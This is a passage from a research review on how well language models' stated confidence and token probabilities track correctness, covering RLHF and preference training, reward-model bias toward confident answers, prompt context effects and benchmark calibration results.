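Taking the most common answer also pushes the estimate upward. Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. In ten samples the split is usually uneven, and the more common answer gets an average share of about 0.62. If the model is right half the time, it will look overconfident by 12 percentage points even though its actual probabilities are calibrated. This could account for some of the ECE in the label probability column, particularly on difficult questions where the samples disagree. It can't explain the largest errors, such as gpt-3.5-turbo's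 0.451 on TruthfulQA, but it could matter for a comparison as close as 0.256 against 0.234.

However, counting the ten sampled answers by meaning avoids the paraphrase problem of token probabilities, so it isn't clear whether exact token probabilities would have done better or worse.

More recent tests with sampled answers are inconclusive. Meyer and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among three extra samples, using Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on the 99 TriviaQA questions they kept. Stated confidence was better on every measure. For Sonnet, its ECE was 0.048, compared with 0.144 for agreement, and its AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.790. All three extra samples repeated the model's wrong answer in two of Sonnet's eight errors and four of DeepSeek's nine. The direction is the same as in 2023, but with so few errors and only three extra samples, the test is even weaker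 evidence about the underlying probabilities.

The result can change when more answers are sampled. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked OpenAI models each question 100 times and found that o1-preview's answer frequencies roughly matched its accuracy, while the models' stated confidences were consistently too high. Kim and Kang reused the one-guess prompt with open models, whose token probabilities they could read directly, and found that whether stated confidence or token probability was the better signal depended on the prompt in which they read the probabilities. Newer models can also state their confidence poorly. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), several of the 15 frontier models tested had worse Brier scores than a calibrated baseline that guesses at random.

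*Express Your Doubts* (2025) raises a more basic objection to using answer frequency as a confidence. A model that is 70% sure of an answer has no reason to give it only 70% of the time. If the aim is to be right as often as possible, it should give that answer every time. Its answer frequency would then be 1.0 and its accuracy 0.7, which counts as severe overconfidence even though the model has done the best it could. On this view, we should expect the result of Tian and colleagues, because the two methods measure different distributions.

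The argument is sound for a model that always gives its top answer, but GPT-4 evidently hadn't reached that ideal. Such a model would have a frequency of 1.0 on every question, which would be useless for ranking its answers. GPT-4's frequencies ranked its TriviaQA answers about as well as its stated confidence did, so they must still have varied with the difficulty of the question. Its choice of answers therefore retained some information about its uncertainty.

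### The missing base model

Tian and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of Llama 2 70B before and after RLHF, and found that RLHF generally made their calibration worse. They did not ask any base model to state its confidence, so their main tables do not show how tuning changed stated confidence, only that it had an advantage afterwards.

The same result could have come about in at least three ways. Tuning might have left the stated confidence unchanged while distorting the answer probabilities. The base model might have been bad at stating its confidence and improved as it learned to follow instructions. Or tuning might have damaged both signals, but the answer probabilities more. Only in the first case would stated confidence have preserved something that RLHF removed from the probabilities.

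Filling the gap is hard because a base model asked for a guess and a probability may continue the text in some other way. When Kim and Kang gave the prompt to five base models, they could use 97% of the replies from Qwen3.5-9B but only 16% from Llama-3-8B and 12% from Ministral-3-8B. Similarly, GPT-3 needed dozens of examples before its stated confidence was any good. Where researchers have managed the comparison, it does not favor the first history. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that the stated confidence of six base models on MMLU was poorly calibrated, but that the tuned versions did worse.

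## Does stated confidence itself survive RLHF?

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how preference training changed models' stated confidence. They compared two models that had been through supervised fine-tuning only, Llama3-8B and Tulu-2-7B, with versions further trained on preferences. The Llama version was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF) and the Tulu version with DPO. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and rated its confidence from 0 to 10.

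The supervised models used a broad range of ratings, while the preference-trained versions mostly gave ratings near the top. But higher confidence does not necessarily mean worse calibration. Leng and colleagues also ran PPO themselves on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and measured ECE on six question sets, with immediate answers and with step-by-step reasoning. They write that plain PPO worsened calibration compared with the supervised models, but their own figures for Llama3-8B mostly show the opposite, with ECE falling in nine of the twelve comparisons. For Mistral-7B, ECE rose in most comparisons, usually by less than 0.02.

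CommonsenseQA shows how this can happen. With immediate answers, Llama's ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173 after PPO, while its accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence must have risen from about 93% to 94%, which is less than the rise in accuracy.

### Reward models prefer high numbers

Leng and colleagues suspected that reward models favor confident statements. They tested this on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, by adding a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the responses. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. They then ran four comparisons:

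1. the original pairs, without any confidence score;
2. the better response with a low score against the worse one with a high score;
3. two copies of the better response, one with a high score and one with a low score;
4. two copies of the worse response, again with a high and a low score.

The models tested included ArmoRM, a reward model built for PPO, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, which can act as a reward model because the amount by which DPO raised a response's probability can serve as a reward. Both usually picked the better response in the original pairs, but they picked the worse one much more often when the confidence scores were reversed. When the two responses were identical, both models consistently favored the copy with the high confidence score, even when the response was a bad one.

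This bias can't act directly in ordinary PPO, because the training prompts don't ask for a confidence and the responses rarely contain a score for the reward model to evaluate. In a control run in the same paper, Leng and colleagues added a request for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and kept the ordinary reward model. Afterward, Llama3-8B's AUROC with immediate answers was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six question sets, so its stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.222, higher than before PPO. The effect on Mistral-7B was weaker. For Llama at least, PPO with a biased reward model damaged stated confidence more when the training prompts asked for it than when they didn't.

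### Two ways to correct the reward

The first remedy, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each training pair now gives four responses, because the better and the worse response each appear with a high and a low score. The reward model R learns by minimizing

−E[log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) + log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))]

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preferring the first response. The loss falls when the reward model prefers high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones.

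PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses it. The training program removes the confidence line, scores the rest of the response, and compares this score r̂ with a running average r̄ of recent scores. With the stated confidence s rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward becomes

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5).

Suppose the running average is 1. A response that scores 2 earns 2.8 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, but only 1.2 if it states 0.1. A response that scores 0 earns −0.8 if the model states 0.9 and 0.8 if it states 0.1. Because the adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, the reward is always highest at one end of the scale. PPO-C therefore rewards high confidence on above-average responses and low confidence on below-average ones, but it doesn't reward an accurate probability. Neither remedy requires knowing which answers are correct.

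The table shows results for Llama3-8B with immediate answers, with ECE first and AUROC second. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Question set | Supervised only | PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.093 / 0.607 | 0.068 / 0.651 | 0.027 / 0.612 | 0.032 / 0.589 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 / 0.589 | 0.173 / 0.582 | 0.121 / 0.557 | 0.046 / 0.584 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 / 0.551 | 0.425 / 0.544 | 0.399 / 0.581 | 0.349 / 0.486 |
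| GSM8K | 0.861 / 0.518 | 0.884 / 0.502 | 0.839 / 0.570 | 0.803 / 0.534 |

Both remedies lowered ECE on every dataset and kept accuracy close to that of plain PPO. AUROC did not improve consistently, so the models mostly learned to state lower confidence and became not much better at distinguishing their wrong answers from their right ones. On GSM8K, where the model had to answer without any working, the PPO-C model still stated about 90% confidence on average but got one problem in ten right.

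Applying the PPO-M loss to DPO lowered the ECE of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B from 0.418 to 0.189 on GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, and raised its AUROC from 0.525 to 0.718. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data reached an ECE of 0.346 and an AUROC of 0.595, so the additional training explains only part of the gain.

### From base model to chatbot

The "before" models in these experiments had already learned to follow instructions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues started from base models instead, using two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They tested each base model and its tuned version on MMLU, prompting the tuned version both with plain text and with its chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant messages.

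They first read the probabilities of the four answer letters. Then they put forward each option in turn as the answer and asked for a confidence in it, using P(True), a percentage, or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". Three of every four answers were therefore wrong. A model that gave every option 25% would have an ECE of zero, and one that gave every option 90% would have an ECE of 0.65. Averaged over the six pairs of models, the ECE was:

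| Signal | Base model | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

All four signals got worse with tuning in all six pairs. The chat template made them worse still, though by a smaller amount on average. Stated percentages started out worst and declined the most.

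Comparing the rows with each other is less safe. The letter probabilities for a question's four options can't add up to more than 100%, so they average at most 25%, which is also the share of options that are right. The other three methods rate each option separately, so their ratings can add up to more than 100%. In the usual chat format, the tuned models' confidence in the four options totaled between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method, although only one option could be right.

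### Who is said to have written the answer

Some of this overconfidence depends on whose answer the model is rating. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the tuned models the same question and answer twice, once with the answer in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, and once with the answer in the user's message, along with the question.

Presenting an answer as the model's own raised confidence by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. It also worsened calibration, raising ECE by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. The size of the effect varied a lot between models. With percentages, the difference in ECE was 0.35 for the larger Qwen3 but only 0.02 for the larger Llama, a difference that was not statistically significant. The direction was the same on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2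 also stated higher confidence in answers presented as its own, by 11 points with percentages and 22 with phrases.

Sycophancy would produce the opposite result, since a sycophantic model should rate the user's answer higher. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect an "ownership bias" and suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that it is right, since it would otherwise have given a different one. But in the multiple-choice test, the researchers chose the answers, including the wrong ones, so the model was expressing confidence in choices it hadn't made. The percentage prompt also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", which may account for some of the difference.

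The effect suggests a simple remedy: showing a model its own answer as if the user had written it, then asking how confident it is in that answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that this brings calibration close to the base models' level and sometimes improves on it.

### When higher confidence improves calibration

Most users care more about a model's confidence in the answer it chose than about its confidence in three wrong options. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) measured confidence in the chosen answer, comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three multiple-choice sets. It took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, then used a second prompt to ask for the probability that this answer was correct.

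Stated confidence rose with tuning in all nine comparisons, yet its ECE fell in six of them. The figures for Llama, in percent, show why:

| Question set | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82.2 → 82.2 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 33.0 → 8.5 | 8.0 → 8.5 |
| MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 16.6 → 23.7 | 0.5 → 5.9 |
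| CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 24.0 → 15.9 | 7.7 → 11.5 |

The base model's average stated confidence was a little under 50% on every set, and the tuned model's was a little over 90%. Neither model's average tracked its accuracy across sets. Tuning improved calibration on ARC-Easy because 90% happens to be closer than 49% to an accuracy of 82%, and it worsened calibration on MMLU, where the tuned model was right only 68% of the time. This helps reconcile the results with those of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, because raising every stated confidence greatly worsens calibration when three-quarters of the answers are wrong but can improve it when most are right.

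The ECE of the answer probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, as earlier work would suggest. Even so, stated confidence never had a lower ECE than the answer probabilities in the tuned models, and the two tied only for Llama on ARC-Easy. Tian and colleagues found the reverse for larger commercial models that wrote their own answers, so the advantage they reported for stated confidence does not extend to these small models on multiple-choice questions.

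### Confidence on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, describes how the set was built and how the first models performed on it. The models gave each answer with a confidence from 0% to 100%. The paper reports root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, giving large gaps more weight than ECE does.

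In early 2025 the results were very bad. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that OpenAI's o1 stated 93% confidence on average but got only 8% of the questions right. The later o3 stated 55% and got about 20% right, which cut the calibration error from 83 to 34. Replacing o3's stated confidence with random numbers between 0 and 100 gave an error of 36, only slightly worse, and Han and colleagues saw no clear relationship between o3's confidence and its accuracy on these questions.

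On GSM8K, o3 got 97% of the questions right but stated an average confidence of only 84%. Asking it to explain its confidence as well raised the average to 90% and reduced the calibration error from 24 to 9, even though o3 didn't give the explanation.

The way the organizers chose the questions also made the early models look more overconfident. They tested each question on several leading models and kept it only if the models failed or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance on average. Even a perfectly calibrated model is sometimes confident and wrong, and a test made up of those cases will make it look overconfident. The organizers did not use later models to filter the questions, so this affects those models less, though they may make some of the same mistakes as the earlier ones.

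Accuracy has since risen a lot. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The newest calibration figures, from the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page (latest notice September 2026), cover models with accuracies up to 54.8%. The table compares the leaderboard's top three entries with some older models. The last column gives the approximate calibration error each model would have if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

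| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| First place, 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second place, 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Third place, 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

The models in first and third place were only slightly better calibrated than if they had claimed to be certain every time. Their calibration errors are far below o1's mainly because they get more questions right. The second-place model's error of 20 is well below what its accuracy alone would explain, so a model can be much better calibrated on these questions than its closest competitors. A low error also becomes easier to achieve as accuracy rises. At 74% accuracy, a model that always claimed 100% confidence would have an error of about 26, lower than o3's.

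### Does longer reasoning help?

Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested the stated confidence of four such models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models were well calibrated on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They were poorly calibrated on StrategyQA, which needs several steps of inference; GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; and SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. They often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong.

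For three of the four models, ECE had an almost perfect negative correlation with accuracy across the question sets. We would expect this if a model states about the same high confidence on every set, because the gap between confidence and accuracy then depends only on accuracy. Claude's ECE was less closely correlated with accuracy (−0.69), and Claude was the best calibrated of the four.

Mei and colleagues then varied how long Claude and o3-mini reasoned. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, little changed. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly, ECE rose much more, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers. Calibration improved on average over the five datasets, although Mei and colleagues write in the abstract that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. A plausible explanation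 for the differences between datasets is that more reasoning can solve a physics problem but can't supply a fact the model never learned, and the extra text may still make a guess look better supported.

Calibration sometimes improved when a model reviewed the earlier reasoning and answer in a new session and stated its confidence again. A neutral request to do this slightly raised the average ECE, but asking the model to find flaws in the reasoning lowered it, especially on SimpleQA. The benefit seems to come from looking for mistakes and not simply from starting a new session. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but Claude became more overconfident.

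### Where stated confidence is calibrated

Difficulty explains much of the variation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 tuned models released in 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test. All but the smallest model were underconfident on the easier SciQ and on reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test. People show the same pattern, which Michael and colleagues attribute to confidence changing less with difficulty than accuracy does.

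One experiment varied difficulty without changing the kind of question. Models guessed how long a person of a given sex and age would live, then stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the correct answer. US life tables supplied the true probability. On average, the models stated a 34% chance of being within one year, when the true figure was 10%. For 20 years, they stated 81%, and the true figure was 92%.

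Here the five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six others, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150, although their guesses were only slightly more accurate. The correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest. This is good evidence that tuned models can state accurate probabilities. However, a model with some recall of life tables can calculate the answer, which is easier than estimating whether it has recalled an obscure fact correctly.

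There is little evidence that stated confidence *remains* calibrated through tuning. The closest examples are on easy questions, where a moderate calibration error changed little. Mistral-7B's ECE on SciQ was 0.095 before PPO and 0.097 after it, and on ARC-Easy it was 0.108 for the base model and 0.119 for the instruction-tuned one. In most other comparisons, stated confidence was already poorly calibrated before the training. Tuned models whose stated confidence *is* calibrated are easier to find, such as GPT-4 on TriviaQA or the reasoning models on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. But these models got most of the questions right, so stating high confidence every time would also have given a fairly low ECE.

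## How much does the comparison depend on the way confidence is measured?

Tian and colleagues' results favor stated confidence, but two other early comparisons favor measures based on the model's answers. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that agreement among sampled answers worked better than stated confidence. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, found that token probabilities worked better than stated confidence, especially on less common questions. Differences in tasks, prompts and definitions of confidence explain much of the disagreement.

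### Agreement after reasoning

Xiong and colleagues tested five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on eight sets of questions covering arithmetic, common sense, symbolic puzzles, law and ethics. On five of them, they compared GPT-3.5's stated confidence with the agreement among five sampled responses. For both measures, the model reasoned step by step before answering.

On average, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.564 and an ECE of 0.250, compared with 0.730 and 0.187 for agreement. The largest difference was on GSM8K, where AUROC was 0.548 for stated confidence and 0.927 for agreement. Each sample there was a new attempt at the problem, so agreement showed whether several calculations led to the same number. Sampling can't check a remembered fact in this way, because a model that has learned it wrongly may repeat the error every time. This may be why Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence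 did better than agreement on TriviaQA.

Agreement had a clearer advantage in ranking than in calibration. When Xiong and colleagues asked for several guesses with a probability for each, stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.178, slightly better than agreement's 0.187. But these figures describe different sets of answers, because the prompt also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 solved 80% of the GSM8K problems when it reasoned first and only 23% when it gave several guesses.

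### A threshold learned from the answers

Ni and colleagues asked four tuned models factual questions and told them to add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. For the token signal, they averaged the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and counted the model as confident if the average was above a threshold. They chose the threshold that worked best on 20% of the questions and tested it on the rest. They report the share of answers on which the model was either confident and right or unconfident and wrong.

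Most of the questions came from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches. Two GPT-3.5 models also had to name the parents of celebrities and, in the less common direction, a child of a given parent. The last column of the table shows the score for treating all answers in a set as certain or all as uncertain, whichever works better. All figures are percentages.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Stated | Token probability | Best constant |
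|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 29.6 | 45.1 | 72.5 | 70.4 |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 29.9 | 62.6 | 71.9 | 70.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, Natural Questions | 40.2 | 51.8 | 65.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Natural Questions | 42.3 | 52.5 | 67.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, parents | 54.8 | 64.2 | 68.5 | 54.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, parents | 57.8 | 62.0 | 76.7 | 57.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, children | 15.4 | 72.4 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
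| GPT-3.5 Turbo, children | 13.2 | 68.0 | 88.2 | 86.8 |

Token probability beat stated confidence in every row, and by more on children than on parents. But on children, token probability was less than two points better than calling every answer uncertain. It also had the advantage of a threshold set using questions that the models mostly got wrong, while the stated "certain" and "uncertain" were not tuned in this way.

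Ni and colleagues also report how each signal correlated with correctness without a threshold. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, token probability correlated much more strongly than stated confidence on parents (0.58 against 0.18), but only slightly more strongly on children (0.42 against 0.37). For GPT-3.5 Instruct, stated confidence had the slightly stronger correlation on children. Token probability was therefore informative, but its larger advantage on less common questions came mostly from the threshold.

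### One answer in different contexts

The studies also took their probabilities from different prompts. Tian and colleagues sampled answers with a prompt that didn't ask for the model's confidence, while Ni and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues used prompts that did. Kim and Kang designed an experiment to measure how much this difference matters.

Kim and Kang tested five tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU, for 20 combinations of model and dataset. The models wrote their own answers, even to questions that are normally multiple-choice, and stated their confidence using Tian and colleagues' one-guess prompt. Kim and Kang then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, changed only the text before the answer, and measured the answer's token probability again.

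In the *bare context*, this text was the question followed by "Answer:". In the *generating context*, it was the full prompt that had produced the answer, up to the word "Guess:". Switching from the bare to the generating context changed the gap in ECE between stated confidence and token probability by an average of 0.287, nearly the average size of the gap in the bare context (0.304). In 8 of the 20 combinations, the switch changed which signal was better calibrated, and in all 8 the difference was statistically clear in both contexts.

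The average token probability was 0.149 in the bare context and 0.732 in the generating context. It was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations in the bare context and above it in all 20 in the generating context, so the same answers can look underconfident or overconfident depending on the context in which their probability is measured.

Which context gives the lower ECE depends largely on accuracy. An average probability of 0.15 is closer than 0.73 to an accuracy of 30%, but 0.73 is closer to an accuracy of 60%. These effects almost cancel out over the 20 combinations, so the average ECE of token probability was 0.309 in one context and 0.308 in the other. Stated confidence had a higher average ECE, 0.433. These small models stated high confidence even in wrong answers, and the questions were difficult without their answer options.

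The context also affected ranking. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 in the bare context and 0.757 in the generating context, and it was higher in the generating context for all 20 combinations. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so it looks better than token probability in the bare context but worse in the generating context.

### Why the context matters

Kim and Kang then added the parts of the generating prompt one at a time. The table shows the averages for the same answers.

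| Text before the answer | Mean token probability | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bare context | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question, then "Guess:" | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| Full prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The instruction to give only a short guess had the largest effect. Asking for a probability raised the average token probability a little further but left AUROC almost unchanged.

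A likely explanation is the uncertainty about format that He and colleagues described. After a bare question, a chat model may start with "The first president of the United States was", so "George Washington" gets a low probability as the opening words even if the model would give that answer every time. The instruction makes a short answer the expected format, so the probability depends more on how likely the model is to give that answer rather than another.

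This makes the bare context a poor baseline for a chat model. When Kim and Kang used the short-answer instruction as the baseline instead, switching to the generating context shifted the ECE gap by only 0.113 and the AUROC gap by 0.050, and there was no statistically clear change in which signal was better. The larger figures show how much a careless choice of prompt can mislead, but two reasonable prompts may differ much less.

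An answer also gets a higher probability in the generating context because the model chose it there. To measure this effect, Kim and Kang collected a second answer to each question using the short-answer instruction. The two answers had almost the same average probability in the bare context, but in the generating context the answer produced there scored 0.187 higher. Some of the apparent overconfidence therefore comes from measuring the probability in the same context where the model chose that exact wording.

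The shift was at least as large in four bigger tuned models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in base models, averaging 0.140 for ECE and 0.137 for AUROC, and token probability ranked answers better in the generating context in only 9 of 20 combinations. Tuning may make answer probabilities more dependent on instructions, but this comparison can't establish that, because three of the five base models gave few usable replies. These three also had no chat template, so their contexts differed slightly.

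### Wordings, letters and length

Even with a fixed prompt, one wording of an answer still loses probability to the others, as Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition*. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as

Σ [P(all wordings of the answer) − P(the listed wording)],

summed over the possible answers. Suppose a model gives "computer" 0.6, "radio" 0.2 and all other strings together 0.2. Even if every other string meant "radio", its total would be only 0.4, so "computer" would still be the model's answer. But the probability of the claim "computer" could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8, which matters for calibration.

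*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found a loss of calibration in tuned models after grouping sampled answers by meaning, so competition for probability between different wordings of the same answer can't explain that loss.

Stated confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. When Kim and Kang gave models correct TriviaQA answers to rate, the models stated 0.114 more confidence in the dataset's main version of an answer than in the first alternative on its list.

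Lettered options remove most of the competition and specify the format. Kim and Kang found that, with options, the context shifted the ECE gap by less than 0.06 for four of their five models, but by up to 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on eight tasks with fixed options and found that removing the request for a confidence barely changed the option probabilities. The multiple-choice evidence that RLHF causes overconfidence therefore depends less on the choice of prompt than comparisons of free-form answers do.

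A confidence score for a longer output has to combine the probabilities of its tokens. Xiong and colleagues tried both the product and its length-normalized version, the geometric mean, with GPT-3. On GSM8K, with a prompt asking for several guesses, normalization raised ECE from 0.077 to 0.724 but barely changed AUROC (0.698 and 0.706). On StrategyQA, with step-by-step reasoning, it lowered ECE from 0.676 to 0.068, again with almost no change in AUROC.

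Neither version was better at recognizing right answers. The product of many token probabilities is close to zero, so its ECE is close to the model's accuracy. The product therefore looked well calibrated on GSM8K, where GPT-3 got only 12% of the problems right with that prompt, and badly calibrated on StrategyQA, where it got 68% of the questions right.

### Clustering on round numbers

Stated confidence is a coarse measure because models use only a few of the available numbers. Xiong and colleagues found that the stated values were typically multiples of 5 and mostly between 80% and 100%. They suggest that the models may be imitating how people talk about confidence.

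More recent models also state only a few of the confidence values available to them. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values from 0 to 100, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini stated a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those.

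The confidence scale affected the results. Dai and Wang measured how well confidence separated right from wrong answers relative to performance on the task, with 1 as the ideal. A scale from 0 to 20 gave better scores than one from 0 to 100 for every model, raising GPT-5.2 from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. With a scale from 60 to 100, the models didn't spread their replies over the range and scored worse. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, more than half the replies were still multiples of 5, and up to 21% fell well outside the scale.

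A few round numbers can still rank answers roughly, and average AUROC on the standard scale was between 0.74 and 0.88. Dai and Wang warn that ECE is unreliable when many replies share a value, because a small change in the bins can move a large group of answers. The choice of bins hardly mattered in Kim and Kang's data, where the better signal changed with the context in 8 combinations whether they used 5 bins or 50.

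Rewording the request also changes stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again in equivalent ways, such as asking for the probability that an answer was wrong instead of right. The values changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, enough to move 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

### Errors of scale and errors of ranking

These measurement choices can cause two kinds of error. An error of scale makes confidence too high or too low without changing how the answers rank. An error of ranking gives some wrong answers at least as much confidence as right ones. Recalibration with an increasing function can correct errors of scale but not errors of ranking.

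A model can have a low calibration error even when its stated confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. In Xiong and colleagues' GSM8K test with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 stated 100% confidence every time and got 93.6% of the problems right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.064, but its stated confidence was the same for every answer and so could not be used to identify the wrong ones.

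Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, measured the probabilities that 14 chat models assigned to answer letters on five multiple-choice sets. Most of the models were clearly overconfident. The more accurate models were no better calibrated, but their probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this separation, rose from 0.518 for Falcon 7B, which got 29% of the questions right, to 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo, which got 87% right. Plaut et al. conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. The results show that a lot of information remains, but measuring how much was lost would require testing the base versions of these models as well.

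RLHF seems to have mostly distorted the scale of the probabilities in Anthropic's policies, but in Kim and Kang's experiment, context also affected how well the probabilities ranked correct answers above wrong ones. Kim and Kang recalibrated the token probabilities separately in each context using isotonic regression, which can change the values but not reverse their order. The average Brier score was still better in the generating context, at 0.170 compared with 0.196 in the bare context.

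Using a correction from one context in the other raised the average Brier score to about 0.32 in both directions, which is worse than the 0.25 from stating 50% for every answer. A temperature or threshold therefore has to come from the same kind of prompt it will be used with.

Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.135 between stated confidence and token probability across individual answers. The correlation tended to be higher where the stated values were more spread out, but the gap between the two measures was also larger there. Getting a model to use more of the scale may help its stated confidence rank the answers without making the numbers accurate.

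### What a fair test must hold fixed

The proposed dissociation is that RLHF distorts a model's answer probabilities but leaves its stated confidence intact. Testing this requires measuring both in the same model before and after tuning, on the same questions and with the same grading rule. The grading rule can matter a lot. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with a reference answer, the ECE gap changed by 0.181 in the bare context but by only 0.005 in the generating context.

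The comparison should also use the same answers, which is difficult because tuning changes the model's answers. Researchers could give both versions of the model a fixed set of answers to rate, but in Kim and Kang's tests with supplied answers, models stated only 0.056 more confidence in a correct answer than in another model's plausible wrong one. Looking only at questions where the base and tuned versions gave the same answer would be a useful additional check, although it would favor easy questions.

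Both versions also need the same instruction and the same solved examples, if any, with only the chat template differing. Researchers should take token probabilities from the prompt that produced the answer and combine them the same way throughout the test. If they use labeled questions to set a temperature or threshold for one signal, they should do the same for the other.

Finally, the test should report AUROC as well as calibration before and after correction. If stated confidence loses its advantage once both signals have been recalibrated, tuning has mainly changed the scale of the answer probabilities. If tuning lowers the AUROC of token probability while the AUROC of stated confidence stays about the same, that would be evidence that stated confidence preserves information the answer probabilities lose. Proskurina and colleagues used a similar design, measuring both signals in base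 and tuned versions of three models, but they let the answers change and asked for confidence in a separate prompt.

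## Why would training for reward make answer probabilities overconfident?

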